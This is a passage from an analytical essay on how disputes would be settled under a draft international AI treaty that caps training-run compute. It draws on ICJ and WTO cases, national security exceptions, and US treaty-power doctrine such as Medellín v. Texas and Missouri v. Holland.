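The judges declined to answer, holding that mediation, arbitration and every other peaceful method of settling a dispute depend on the consent of each state involved. A state can consent once and for all, as members of the League had done by joining, or for a single case. The judges also needed to know whether Russia had made the promise, a question of fact they could hardly investigate without Russian evidence.

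The consent rule is looser for advisory opinions than for judgments. In 1950 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about the peace treaties that Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had signed with the Allies in 1947, and the Court answered despite the three countries' objections. Judge Zoričič dissented, arguing that the need for consent follows from the sovereign equality of states and so covers advisory opinions too (*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Zoričič*). Burton (2019) instead treats the Carelia principle as allowing judges to refuse such requests but not requiring them to. According to Baetens, in *Introductory Remarks by Freya Baetens*, states have made advisory opinions a central part of their litigation strategies since 2004. France could try to persuade the General Assembly to ask the Court whether the Technical Body had exceeded its powers, though the answer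 would not be binding.

The International Court of Justice can issue a binding judgment only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, whether by special agreement, through a treaty clause, or in general declarations made in advance. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made such a declaration. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has one in force. An AI treaty with no clause on courts would therefore probably leave no court with jurisdiction over the United States or China.

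### Who decides under the MIRI draft

Article XI of the MIRI draft starts with consultation and ends with a decision by the Executive Council. Suppose China believes that the French laboratory's synthetic data takes its run over the Strict Threshold:

1. China notifies France, the Director-General and the Council. France has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy China, it can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council can have the Technical Body collect documents and recommend a solution. It can also call a challenge inspection, in which case France must open the site within 24 hours.
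3. If the Council determines that France has violated the agreement, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to reply. They suggest that even five days may be too long. But the deadlines apply only to the accused state and not to the Council, so a thirty-day emergency order could expire before anyone ruled on a complaint about it.

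Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves or a challenge inspection of their own sites, but France cannot. In this example, China would help decide its own complaint, and the article gives France no appeal to a court or an arbitrator.

The procedure also assumes that one party is complaining about another. France might instead object that the Technical Body had misread the definition of a training run. Article XI lets a party raise concerns about the agreement's implementation, but it sets out no steps for a complaint against the Technical Body. The Council would presumably decide, although it appoints the Technical Body's head.

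Article XII lets a party with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence take Protective Actions before any ruling, if they are necessary and proportionate. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding that it had bombed a data centre without good reason. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

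### The settlement thesis

Some people argue that the mechanisms a state accepts define its sovereignty. The argument draws on another opinion from 1923. In 1921, France had issued a decree giving French nationality to many people born in Tunisia, then a French protectorate, who had a parent also born there. A similar decree covered the French zone of Morocco. Some of the people affected were British subjects, including Maltese families in Tunisia. Britain proposed arbitration, but France refused, arguing that nationality was a matter for the territorial authority alone. The League's Covenant barred its Council from making recommendations on matters that international law left solely to one party.

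The Council asked the Permanent Court whether the dispute over France's nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco was solely France's business. The judges replied, in *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, that whether a matter belongs to a state alone is "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. States were in principle free to decide who their nationals were, but could limit that freedom by treaty. Britain was relying on treaties that might well apply, so the dispute was not solely France's business. The judges did not decide whether the decrees were lawful, and pointed out that a state can lose exclusive jurisdiction over a matter and still have the right to act as it did.

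The same reasoning would apply to AI. The size of a training run is largely a domestic matter until a country joins a treaty about it. The argument that settlement defines sovereignty, or the settlement thesis, builds on this:

1. A state is free to act as it chooses where it has no international obligation.
2. Its treaties therefore help to determine how far its freedom extends.
3. The parties to a treaty often disagree about what it requires.
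4. If they have agreed on a decision-maker, the treaty requires what the decision-maker says it requires.
5. The decision-maker therefore helps to determine where the state's freedom ends.
6. Each state chooses, by giving or withholding consent, which decision-makers to accept.
7. A state's sovereignty is therefore defined by the settlement mechanisms it has accepted.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound, and they explain why the dispute over synthetic data matters so much. The laboratory could probably continue if French judges interpreted "training run", but it might have to stop if the Executive Council did, even though France would have signed the same words in both cases.

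Step 4 is too strong. H. L. A. Hart compared judges to the scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but can still be wrong under the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer said, the players would be playing a different game. Likewise, a final decision settles what the parties must do without proving that they had promised to do it. A judgment of the International Court also binds only the states in that case.

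The Carelia dispute shows a further problem with the conclusion. Finland and Russia both accepted that the Treaty of Dorpat bound them, so Russia had whatever obligations the treaty gave it, even though no court could rule on them. Where states have agreed on no decision-maker, each interprets the treaty for itself, which makes obligations easier to evade but does not remove them.

The more modest claim in step 5 still stands. Settlement mechanisms determine who decides the limits of a state's freedom when others contest them. This matters a great deal for the state's exclusive authority at home, but it does not determine whether the state is independent. Britain has accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and China has not, but nobody infers from this that one is more of a state than the other.

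### The rival claim: whoever has the last word

An older tradition holds that the sovereign is whoever makes the final decision, and that a settlement mechanism doesn't make it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, gave the most famous statement of this view in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argued that legal rules work only in normal conditions. No constitution can foresee every emergency or specify what each will require, so somebody must decide when an emergency exists and the usual rules no longer apply. Schmitt considered that person the sovereign, even if the constitution gives the title to someone else.

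The argument largely carries over to treaties. A treaty gives a body certain powers, and sooner or later a member will say the body has exceeded them. If the body decides whether it has, it can enlarge its powers one ruling at a time. If the member decides, each ruling binds that member only for as long as the member agrees. Adding a higher court just moves the problem, since somebody has to decide whether that court has exceeded its own powers. Nineteenth-century German jurists called the power to determine one's own powers *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Many of them treated it as the test of whether the new German federation or its member states were sovereign. Germany's constitutional court still claims a version of this power against the EU.

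Governments often write treaties as though they agreed with Schmitt. When the United States accepted the International Court's general jurisdiction in 1946, the Senate excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". France made a similar reservation and lost a case against Norway in 1957 because Norway was entitled to rely on it too. The British judge Hersch Lauterpacht thought such reservations invalid, since a state that decides for itself whether a court may judge it has hardly accepted the court's jurisdiction. The MIRI draft has the same type of clause, which lets a party withdraw if *it decides* that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

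International lawyers use "competence-competence" more narrowly, to mean a tribunal's power to decide whether it has jurisdiction over a case. States have expressly granted that power to the International Court and to tribunals under the law of the sea convention. It lets judges interpret the limits of their mandate but not extend them. This partly answers Schmitt's dilemma, because a body can have the final say on a question without having unlimited power. But a tribunal could still make a serious mistake about its own jurisdiction, with no one able to correct it.

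The rival claim is weak mainly because being able to refuse is not the same as being entitled to refuse. A debtor still owes the money even if nobody can collect it. The claim also assumes that somebody must have the last word, and in many countries nobody does. The US Supreme Court can strike down a statute, but Congress and the states can amend the Constitution, and later judges will interpret the amendment.

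### What a refusal can mean

A government that defies a ruling may have a legal defence if it never accepted the decision-maker's authority or had already withdrawn its acceptance. Otherwise, it is breaking its promise to comply.

The peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sent disputes to three-person commissions, with each side naming one member. The three governments refused to name theirs. In 1950 the International Court advised that they had a duty to do so, but also that the UN Secretary-General could not set up a commission without their members. The governments had breached their treaties, yet they never faced a ruling on the original human rights complaint.

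In the early 1980s the United States armed rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government and laid mines in its harbours. After learning that Nicaragua was about to sue, the United States announced on 6 April 1984 that its acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua filed its case three days later. In its 1946 declaration accepting jurisdiction, the United States had promised six months' notice before termination, and the judges held it to that promise. The United States also argued that Nicaragua had never completed its own acceptance, which dated from 1929. Eleven of the sixteen judges accepted Nicaragua's declaration as a basis for the case, and fifteen found jurisdiction on at least one ground.

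In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice. In October it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, effective April 1986. That June the court ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States did not pay, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 under a new government.

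The United States lawfully ended its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in October 1985, but only for future cases. It remained a party to this one, so its refusal to comply was a breach. Schmitt's followers can reply that the breach had few consequences for a country with a veto. Yet the American government acted as though consent mattered. It gave the notice it had promised, and in 1987 it used a treaty clause to sue Italy in the same court.

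China claims historic rights over much of the South China Sea. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the law of the sea convention, which both countries had ratified. The convention provides for compulsory arbitration but lets states exclude some subjects from it, and in 2006 China had excluded sea boundaries, historic titles and military activities. China refused to take part in the case. It argued that the dispute was really about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded.

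In 2015 the five arbitrators ruled that they could hear much of the case. In July 2016 they ruled that China's claim to historic rights had no legal basis where it went beyond the zones the convention allows. They did not decide who owned any island, and they declined to rule on a stand-off between Chinese and Philippine vessels because it was a military activity. China declared the award null and void.

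China's objection was serious, because rights over the sea are hard to separate from ownership of the islands in it. But by ratifying the convention, China had accepted that the tribunal would decide any dispute about its own jurisdiction. China's refusal was therefore a legal breach, even if the arbitrators were mistaken. China continued to patrol the waters and lost nothing it already held. But it also stayed in the convention and published a long legal argument that it had never consented, which would have been unnecessary if it recognised no authority but its own.

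These cases suggest that a ruling against the United States or China under an AI treaty would establish an obligation but might not change either country's behavior. The two countries would also need to agree, before any dispute arose, on who decides whether a complaint falls within the treaty.

### How one member stopped the WTO's appeals

The United States found a different way to avoid unwelcome rulings at the WTO. Three-person panels hear trade disputes there, and until 2019 the losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven. Members appoint its judges by consensus, which let the United States block new appointments until too few judges remained to hear a case. Pelc notes that the United States, the system's principal architect, has deprived 166 members of the mechanism that upheld trade rules for a quarter of a century.

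A panel's report is not binding while an appeal is pending. A country that loses can therefore stop the case by appealing to a body with no judges, a move lawyers call an "appeal into the void."

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, and the United States blocked the proposal for the 102nd time. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that American diplomats repeated that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, and recalled 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. This is again the complaint that interpretation turns into lawmaking. Members could have corrected a bad ruling by adopting a binding interpretation of their own, but they never assembled the majority this required.

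At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 percent, and the United States objected. The objection only delays the panel, since under WTO rules a second request succeeds unless every member opposes it. But if Brazil wins, the United States can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

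Other members have built a substitute for the Appellate Body. By Pelc's count, sixteen of them founded the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in 2020, under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 states, counted separately. In March 2026, the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) listed China, Japan, Brazil and Britain among the participants, but not the United States or India. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years.

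This case fits neither theory neatly. The United States is still bound by the trade agreements and still answers complaints before panels. It used a veto that the rules gave it, although Colombia's group maintains that members also have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise. Sixty-two members chose to restore binding appeals among themselves, which is hard to explain if states value having the final say above everything else. One of them is China, which rejected a maritime award but accepted binding appeals on trade, presumably because it gains more from predictable trade rules.

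The MIRI draft has the same weakness that disabled the Appellate Body, which is that a single state can block appointments. A Council that acts by consensus appoints the draft's Director-General, so if the post fell vacant, either the United States or China could keep it empty. Nobody could then propose a lower threshold or issue an emergency order.

### Exceptions for national security

The dispute between the two theories matters most in practice for national security exceptions. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades it was unclear whether anyone could review a state's claim to this exception.

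A WTO panel first ruled on whether states alone can judge their own security claims in April 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on trucks and trains carrying its goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security, and the United States supported that reading as a third party. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, because that was a matter of fact. The state could largely decide which interests were essential and which measures were necessary, provided that it acted in good faith and the measures were a plausible response to the emergency. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the test, so Russia won.

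In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. WTO panels took a similar approach in December 2022 and ruled against the United States, finding that a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The American government replied that it would not let the WTO decide questions about its essential security. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

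The 2019 approach seems a reasonable compromise because it lets a state judge what an emergency requires but not invent the emergency. The American response shows that this helps little when a major power rejects even that much review.

A treaty's exact wording can still determine who judges necessity. In the Nicaragua case, the United States relied on a 1956 treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The judges contrasted this with the trade agreement's "considers necessary" and concluded that they could decide what was necessary. Article XII of the MIRI draft uses the stricter wording, requiring Protective Actions to be necessary, not just considered necessary by the state taking them. But the Executive Council reviews those actions, and the United States and China have vetoes there, so in practice those two would judge whether their own actions were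 necessary. A state without a veto, such as France, could face sanctions if the Council disagreed with it.

### Binding oneself and binding others

The political scientist Karen Alter argues in *Delegating to International Courts* (2008) that how much sovereignty a government gives up to a court depends less on the court's independence than on whom it judges. When a parliament lets judges resolve contract disputes or check that officials have followed a statute, the judges mainly bind others and help carry out the parliament's wishes. Other courts, such as constitutional courts that can strike down legislation, bind the lawmaker itself.

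When a domestic judge settles a dispute, the parties are usually private, but an international judge may face a government defending its own policy. If jurisdiction is compulsory, that government may not want to be in court at all, and Alter expects it to comply less readily. Alter ranks compulsory jurisdiction among the most burdensome forms of delegation to courts. A prosecutor may yield to political pressure, but it is hard to dissuade a rival state from suing.

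Alter counted 20 international courts. By the time of the study, they had issued 33,057 decisions, opinions and rulings, three quarters of them since 1990. Most of the growth came from courts in roles that bind others, such as reviewing international officials. Alter thinks this explains why so few of the rulings caused controversy.

By this measure, the MIRI draft is lopsided. The Executive Council can find violations, but neither the United States nor China can lose before it, so for them this power binds only others. France would be binding itself to the judgment of two foreign governments. A court with compulsory jurisdiction over every party would be more even-handed, but the two powers would have to accept the kind of jurisdiction that the United States rejected in 1985 and China rejected in 2016.

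States would give up less sovereignty to a court that could judge only the Technical Body. Alter argues that review of international officials does not compromise national sovereignty, even when private companies can bring the cases. Courts in the EU and in two regional organisations in Africa and South America can also annul collective decisions that exceed the organisation's legal powers, which gives an outvoted state some protection. Germany asked the EU's court to annul rules on banana imports that the other members had passed over its objections. Germany lost, but its challenge was decided by a court rather than by the states that had outvoted it.

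France could challenge the synthetic-data ruling by asking such a court whether "training run" covers text from a separate model. The ruling could stay in force until the judges decided, perhaps within thirty days, to address the concern about speed. This would delay the laboratory by a month if France won, but it would prevent a dangerous run from going ahead before the decision.

Alter warns that a court's role can grow, as the European Court of Justice's did when it put European law above national law. States can in theory respond by rewriting the court's mandate, and Alter's *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* describes delegation to courts as a revocable contract. But the contract belongs to the member states collectively, so one dissatisfied government usually can't revise it alone. It can, however, sometimes stop the court from working,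 as happened at the WTO. An AI treaty could guard against this by letting judges stay on until their successors take office.

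## The US treaty power and the domestic force of international decisions

If the Director-General lowers the Strict Threshold to 3 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 March, the order binds the United States as well as France. An American company halfway through a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP might still be free to finish it, because the company has to obey American law and the order may not be part of it. Whether it is depends on how the United States joined the treaty and what Congress did to implement it.

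### Three ways to join

Article II of the Constitution lets the President make a treaty if two thirds of the senators present agree. The House of Representatives has no vote. The Heritage Guide to the Constitution's *Treaty Clause* traces the two-thirds requirement to a quarrel in the 1780s, when Spain offered a trade deal if the United States gave up its demand to use the Mississippi. The northern states wanted the deal and had a majority, but treaties needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states, so the South could block it. The framers also reasoned that a bad treaty would go on binding the country, unlike a bad statute, which Congress could repeal.

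The United States now makes most of its international agreements without this procedure. In international law, every binding agreement between states is a treaty, but American lawyers use the word only for those the Senate has approved and call the rest executive agreements. The ALI Adviser, a blog of the American Law Institute, cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Most executive agreements rest at least partly on a statute.

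| Route | Who approves | Typical subjects | Would it suit a cap on private training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two thirds of the senators present | Arms control, human rights, extradition | Yes, with a statute that applies the cap to companies |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority in each house, before or after signing | Trade | Yes; one statute can approve the agreement and apply the cap |
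| Agreement made by the President alone | President | Recognising governments, settling financial claims | No; the President cannot make law for companies |

A President acting alone could promise to share safety research or hold talks. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, put the 2015 Paris climate agreement among the agreements a President can make alone. Obama joined it, Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A President acting alone could enforce a compute cap only with powers that Congress had already granted.

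The choice between the other two routes is more contested. Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, argues in *The Importance of the Legislature* that only a treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate can subject the country to an international body that makes decisions or settles disputes. He reasons that submitting to such a body surrenders part of the nation's sovereignty. In practice, however, Congress approved both NAFTA and membership of the World Trade Organization by statute, although both agreements set up bodies that decide disputes. NAFTA got 61 votes in the Senate, fewer than the two thirds a treaty needs.

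Lee's argument is stronger for AI than for trade, because the Constitution specifically assigns trade to Congress. The Heritage Guide to the Constitution notes that major arms control agreements have recently gone to the Senate as treaties, and that when the Senate refused to approve the nuclear test ban, nobody thought the President could bypass the refusal. The 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers is an older exception, which both houses approved by joint resolution. The MIRI draft would restrict both military and commercial AI and allow attacks on data centres, so the treaty route would be much safer legally. A narrower agreement that only capped companies' training runs could more easily go through Congress as ordinary legislation. The House would have to vote in either case, because the cap needs a statute.

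### What a treaty can authorise

The Constitution gives the federal government limited powers and leaves the rest to the states, but a valid treaty can support a statute that would otherwise intrude on the states. In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and lower federal courts struck it down for exceeding federal powers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Missouri v. Holland 252 U.S. 416 (1920)*. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which handled Canada's foreign affairs, to protect birds that crossed the border. Congress passed a new law in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued the federal game warden who enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) because the treaty power extends beyond what Congress could do without a treaty.

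The treaty power cannot support a statute that violates individual rights. In 1953 Clarice Covert killed her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, at a base in England, and an American military court tried her without a jury under an agreement with Britain. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try her, and four justices wrote that no agreement with another country can free Congress from the Constitution's limits.

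A cap on FLOP would probably survive a challenge of this kind, although a developer might argue that training a model is a form of expression. Other parts of the MIRI draft are more vulnerable. Its ban on teaching or publishing prohibited research would face First Amendment objections. Foreign inspectors might need a warrant to enter an American data centre without the owner's consent, and owners forced to surrender their chips could demand compensation.

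The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider *Missouri v. Holland* in 2014, in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After learning that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child, Bond went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute covers almost any chemical that can cause harm, unless someone has it for a peaceful purpose.

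In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress had not clearly indicated that the chemical weapons statute should reach purely local crimes. Under the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but the majority avoided the constitutional question.

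In *Bond v. United States*, Justice Scalia would have decided the constitutional question against the government. The Constitution lets Congress pass laws to carry out the power "to make Treaties". Scalia read this as covering laws to pay negotiators, for example, but not laws to implement a treaty once it exists. On any other reading, he argued, Congress would be "only one treaty away from acquiring a general police power". Rosenkranz (2014), in a commentary also titled *Bond v. United States*, calls Scalia's opinion a masterpiece and agrees that *Missouri v. Holland* was wrong. The government argued that the Court had never held that a statute implementing a valid treaty exceeded Congress's powers, and that such a holding might undermine confidence in the United States as a treaty partner.

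Congress could probably impose AI limits without relying on a treaty, because it can regulate interstate and foreign commerce. The government gave up that argument in *Bond v. United States* (2014) before the case reached the Supreme Court, but it would be a strong argument for a compute cap. A training run above 10^24 FLOP takes a large cluster of imported chips and usually produces a model for a national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it struck down a ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there is not an economic activity. Training a large model is much closer to the activity in *Raich*. An unpaid academic's theoretical research would be harder to regulate as commerce, so the government might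 need to rely on *Missouri v. Holland* to restrict it.

Bond's case still shows the risk of vague drafting. Judges would have little room to narrow a statute that banned runs above a stated number of FLOP. If Congress instead copied the MIRI draft's phrase "dangerous AI activities", a court might well refuse to apply it to a student's small experiment.

### Medellín v. Texas

In 1993 José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican who had lived in the United States since preschool, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. He confessed, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, but they did not. Medellín did not raise this violation at his trial or in his first appeal, and the Texas courts later held that he had raised it too late.

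Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice. Both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction over such disputes by ratifying an optional protocol to the convention. In March 2004 the court ruled that 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, were entitled to "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, even if they had missed a state's deadline for raising the issue. In February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the ruling. A week later his administration gave notice that the United States was withdrawing from the protocol. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals still refused to hear Medellín's claim.

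The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) upheld that refusal by six votes to three. Nobody disputed that the United States had an international obligation to comply. The judges had to decide whether the relevant treaties were self-executing, meaning that American courts had to apply them without a further statute. Roberts, for the majority, found that they were not:

- The optional protocol gave the International Court jurisdiction but did not mention the effect of its decisions.
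- Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with those decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act later, not as an instruction to judges.
- The Charter's only remedy for disobedience is to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Automatic enforcement by American judges would have made that veto useless.
- Medellín's lawyers could not name a single country whose courts treated the International Court's judgments as binding.

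Bush's memorandum did not change the result, because the President can't turn an international obligation into domestic law alone. Under the Constitution, such an obligation can become domestic law if the President and Senate make a self-executing treaty, or if Congress passes a statute.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought judges should consider each treaty's subject and context rather than look for explicit wording about domestic effect. He worried that the ruling would cast doubt on some seventy other treaties with similar clauses. Roberts answered that Breyer's approach would give judges unlimited discretion, and that senators could never be sure what they were voting for. That is a good reason to require clear language in new treaties, but applying the requirement to older ones is less fair, because their drafters could not have known that American judges would look for such language.

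Congress passed no statute, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, although the International Court had ordered a stay the month before. In January 2009 the court found that the United States had breached that order.

A threshold decision under the MIRI draft would almost certainly meet the same obstacle, because Article IV places duties on governments, not on companies. The drafters could write that no person may train a model above the threshold, and the Senate could approve the treaty as self-executing. Even then, Congress would have to enact any criminal penalties, since most lawyers accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. A Director-General's order setting a new threshold would be less likely than the treaty to have domestic force, because neither the President nor the Senate would have seen the new number when they approved the text.

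### When the country is bound and the company is not

Suppose Congress has banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and named that figure in the statute. After 1 March, the treaty requires the United States to stop the run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but no American law forbids the run. Federal officials could ask the company to stop. If it refused and the government had no other legal power to compel it, the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

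Congress can close this gap by letting a federal agency update the figure. An agency has given effect to an international decision before. In 1984 the International Court drew the sea boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine, and the federal agency in charge of the oceans then issued a rule that complied with the decision. Agencies normally have to invite public comments on a new rule, which can take months, but the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) notes that actions involving foreign affairs are exempt from key parts of that procedure. An agency might therefore be able to act within the thirty days that an emergency order lasts.

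Congress could also make the treaty body's future decisions enforceable by statute. It already requires American courts to enforce certain awards by international investment arbitrators as if they were final judgments of a state court. An AI statute could define the legal limit as whatever figure the treaty body had most recently set. Each new limit would then bind companies at once, but the statute would raise constitutional questions about delegating lawmaking and about who may exercise federal power.

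Felizardo (2016), in *The Modern Treaty-Executing Power*, would go further. He proposes that a treaty body's later decisions should become US law, with the same rank as federal statutes, if they are constitutional and valid under the treaty's own rules. This would remove the delay. But an order from the Director-General could then presumably displace an earlier Act of Congress, which would be very hard to reconcile with *Medellín*.

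Defenders of the gap between international obligations and domestic law see it as a protection for self-government. A foreign official can create an obligation for the country, but only American institutions can fine a company or send its managers to prison. The House, which has no vote on treaties, can vote on the legislation that implements them. Chief Justice Roberts valued the political branches' freedom to decide whether and how to comply with an international judgment. Britain has a similar gap, since treaties there nearly always need legislation to take effect in domestic law.

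This defence is strong if Congress considers a new threshold and rejects it, because voters then know who decided to break the promise, but it is weak if Congress does nothing. In Medellín's case, the President wanted to comply with the judgment and Congress never voted to defy it, yet the United States still breached it. Other governments could not be expected to treat a breach caused by inaction as an exercise of American democracy. Under the MIRI draft, they might respond with sanctions or, in the worst case, an attack.

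The gap therefore protects self-government mainly before the country joins, when Congress can still decide how much authority to hand over. After that, it mostly makes breach more likely. Congress would do better to pass the implementing statute, including a procedure for later changes, before the President ratifies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998.

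### Later statutes

Even a complete implementing statute would not stop a future Congress from passing a conflicting law. If a statute conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute. A later self-executing treaty also prevails over an earlier statute. In 1888 Congress barred Chinese labourers who had left the country from returning, despite treaties that protected their right to come and go. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1889.

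The same could happen to an AI threshold. If Congress authorised American companies to train models up to 10^25 FLOP and the treaty set a lower limit, federal courts would have to allow the training. Judges try to read statutes so that they don't conflict with treaties, but they couldn't reconcile two different figures. The treaty would still bind the United States internationally, and the other parties could respond to the breach.

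### The Senate's conditions

The Senate can attach conditions when it approves a treaty. Some, called reservations, change what the United States promises to other countries, and so depend on whether the treaty allows them. Others record how the United States understands a clause, or impose domestic requirements on the President.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Four of them would be relevant to an AI treaty:

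- The President must send any amendment adopted at an amendment conference back to the Senate for approval as a treaty.
- The United States may pay the treaty organisation only what Congress has authorised and appropriated.
- Inspectors need a warrant to search a private site if the owner does not consent.
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.

The condition on amendments did not cover the simplified procedure for changing the convention's annexes, so the Senate left technical changes, such as new entries on the list of chemicals, to the executive. The condition on samples is harder to defend, because the convention lets inspectors send samples to approved laboratories in other countries, and a state that bars samples from leaving its territory gives other states a reason to do the same.

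For an AI treaty, the Senate could allow the President to accept thresholds between, for example, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP but require a new vote for anything lower. This condition would be unusually effective under the MIRI draft because the United States has a veto on the Executive Council, and the Senate could require the President to use it against any permanent change outside the range. An emergency order could still bind the United States for up to thirty days. The French parliament would gain little from setting the same condition, because France has no veto.

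### Leaving without the Senate

The Constitution does not specify who can take the United States out of a treaty. In 1793 George Washington's cabinet thought he could end the alliance with France on his own authority. Five years later Congress ended the French treaties by statute. Modern Presidents have usually acted alone. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without a majority opinion on the constitutional question. A lower court also declined to rule when members of Congress challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

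The dispute returned on 7 January 2026, when the Trump administration announced US withdrawal from more than sixty international agreements and organisations. One was the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously. Nevitt and Patel expect the withdrawal to stand because Congress has not objected and judges avoid such cases. The American Law Institute also accepted, in its 2018 summary of the law, that a President may withdraw if the treaty permits it and Congress has set no limits beforehand.

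Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that the president has no general power to withdraw from treaties alone. Under his "mirror image" rule, leaving a treaty that the Senate approved would require either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an Act of Congress. No court has adopted the rule. It would make American promises more reliable, but it would also let 34 senators and a divided Congress keep the country in a treaty that most voters wanted to leave.

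Congress can try to limit in advance the President's power to withdraw from a treaty. In 2023 it barred the President from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. It is unsettled whether such a law is constitutional. Congress had earlier required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites. In 2020 the Justice Department concluded that this requirement unconstitutionally restricted the President.

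If a President withdrew from an AI treaty unilaterally, the implementing statute would remain in force unless Congress had made it conditional on membership. American companies would still face a compute cap even though the United States no longer had an international obligation to impose one. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's original approval of the climate convention survives withdrawal, since the 1992 resolution did not limit it to a single period of membership. By that reasoning, a later President might be able to rejoin an AI treaty without a new Senate vote, even if the treaty body had changed the thresholds in the meantime. The Senate could prevent this by specifying in its resolution that its approval lapses if the United States withdraws.

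## Whether the United States can accept an international body's future decisions

Congress could ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it is less clear that it could ban runs above whatever limit the Director-General sets next year, because no one in the U.S. government would have chosen that limit.

The constitutional difficulty arises mainly when a new limit would bind American companies directly. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, argues that a purely international obligation raises no serious constitutional question, since Congress or the President must still act before anyone's rights change. Edward Swaine, who defends delegation, doubts that this distinction matters so much, because an international obligation can influence what the country does even if it has no force in domestic law. McGinnis replies that many foreign acts influence the United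 States without creating duties under American law. McGinnis is right about the law, but under the MIRI draft a country that ignored its international obligation could face sanctions, so the political branches would not be entirely free to refuse.

The objections to giving a treaty body's decisions direct effect are based on four parts of the Constitution, and a statute that resolves one objection may not resolve the others.

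### Lawmaking by an outsider

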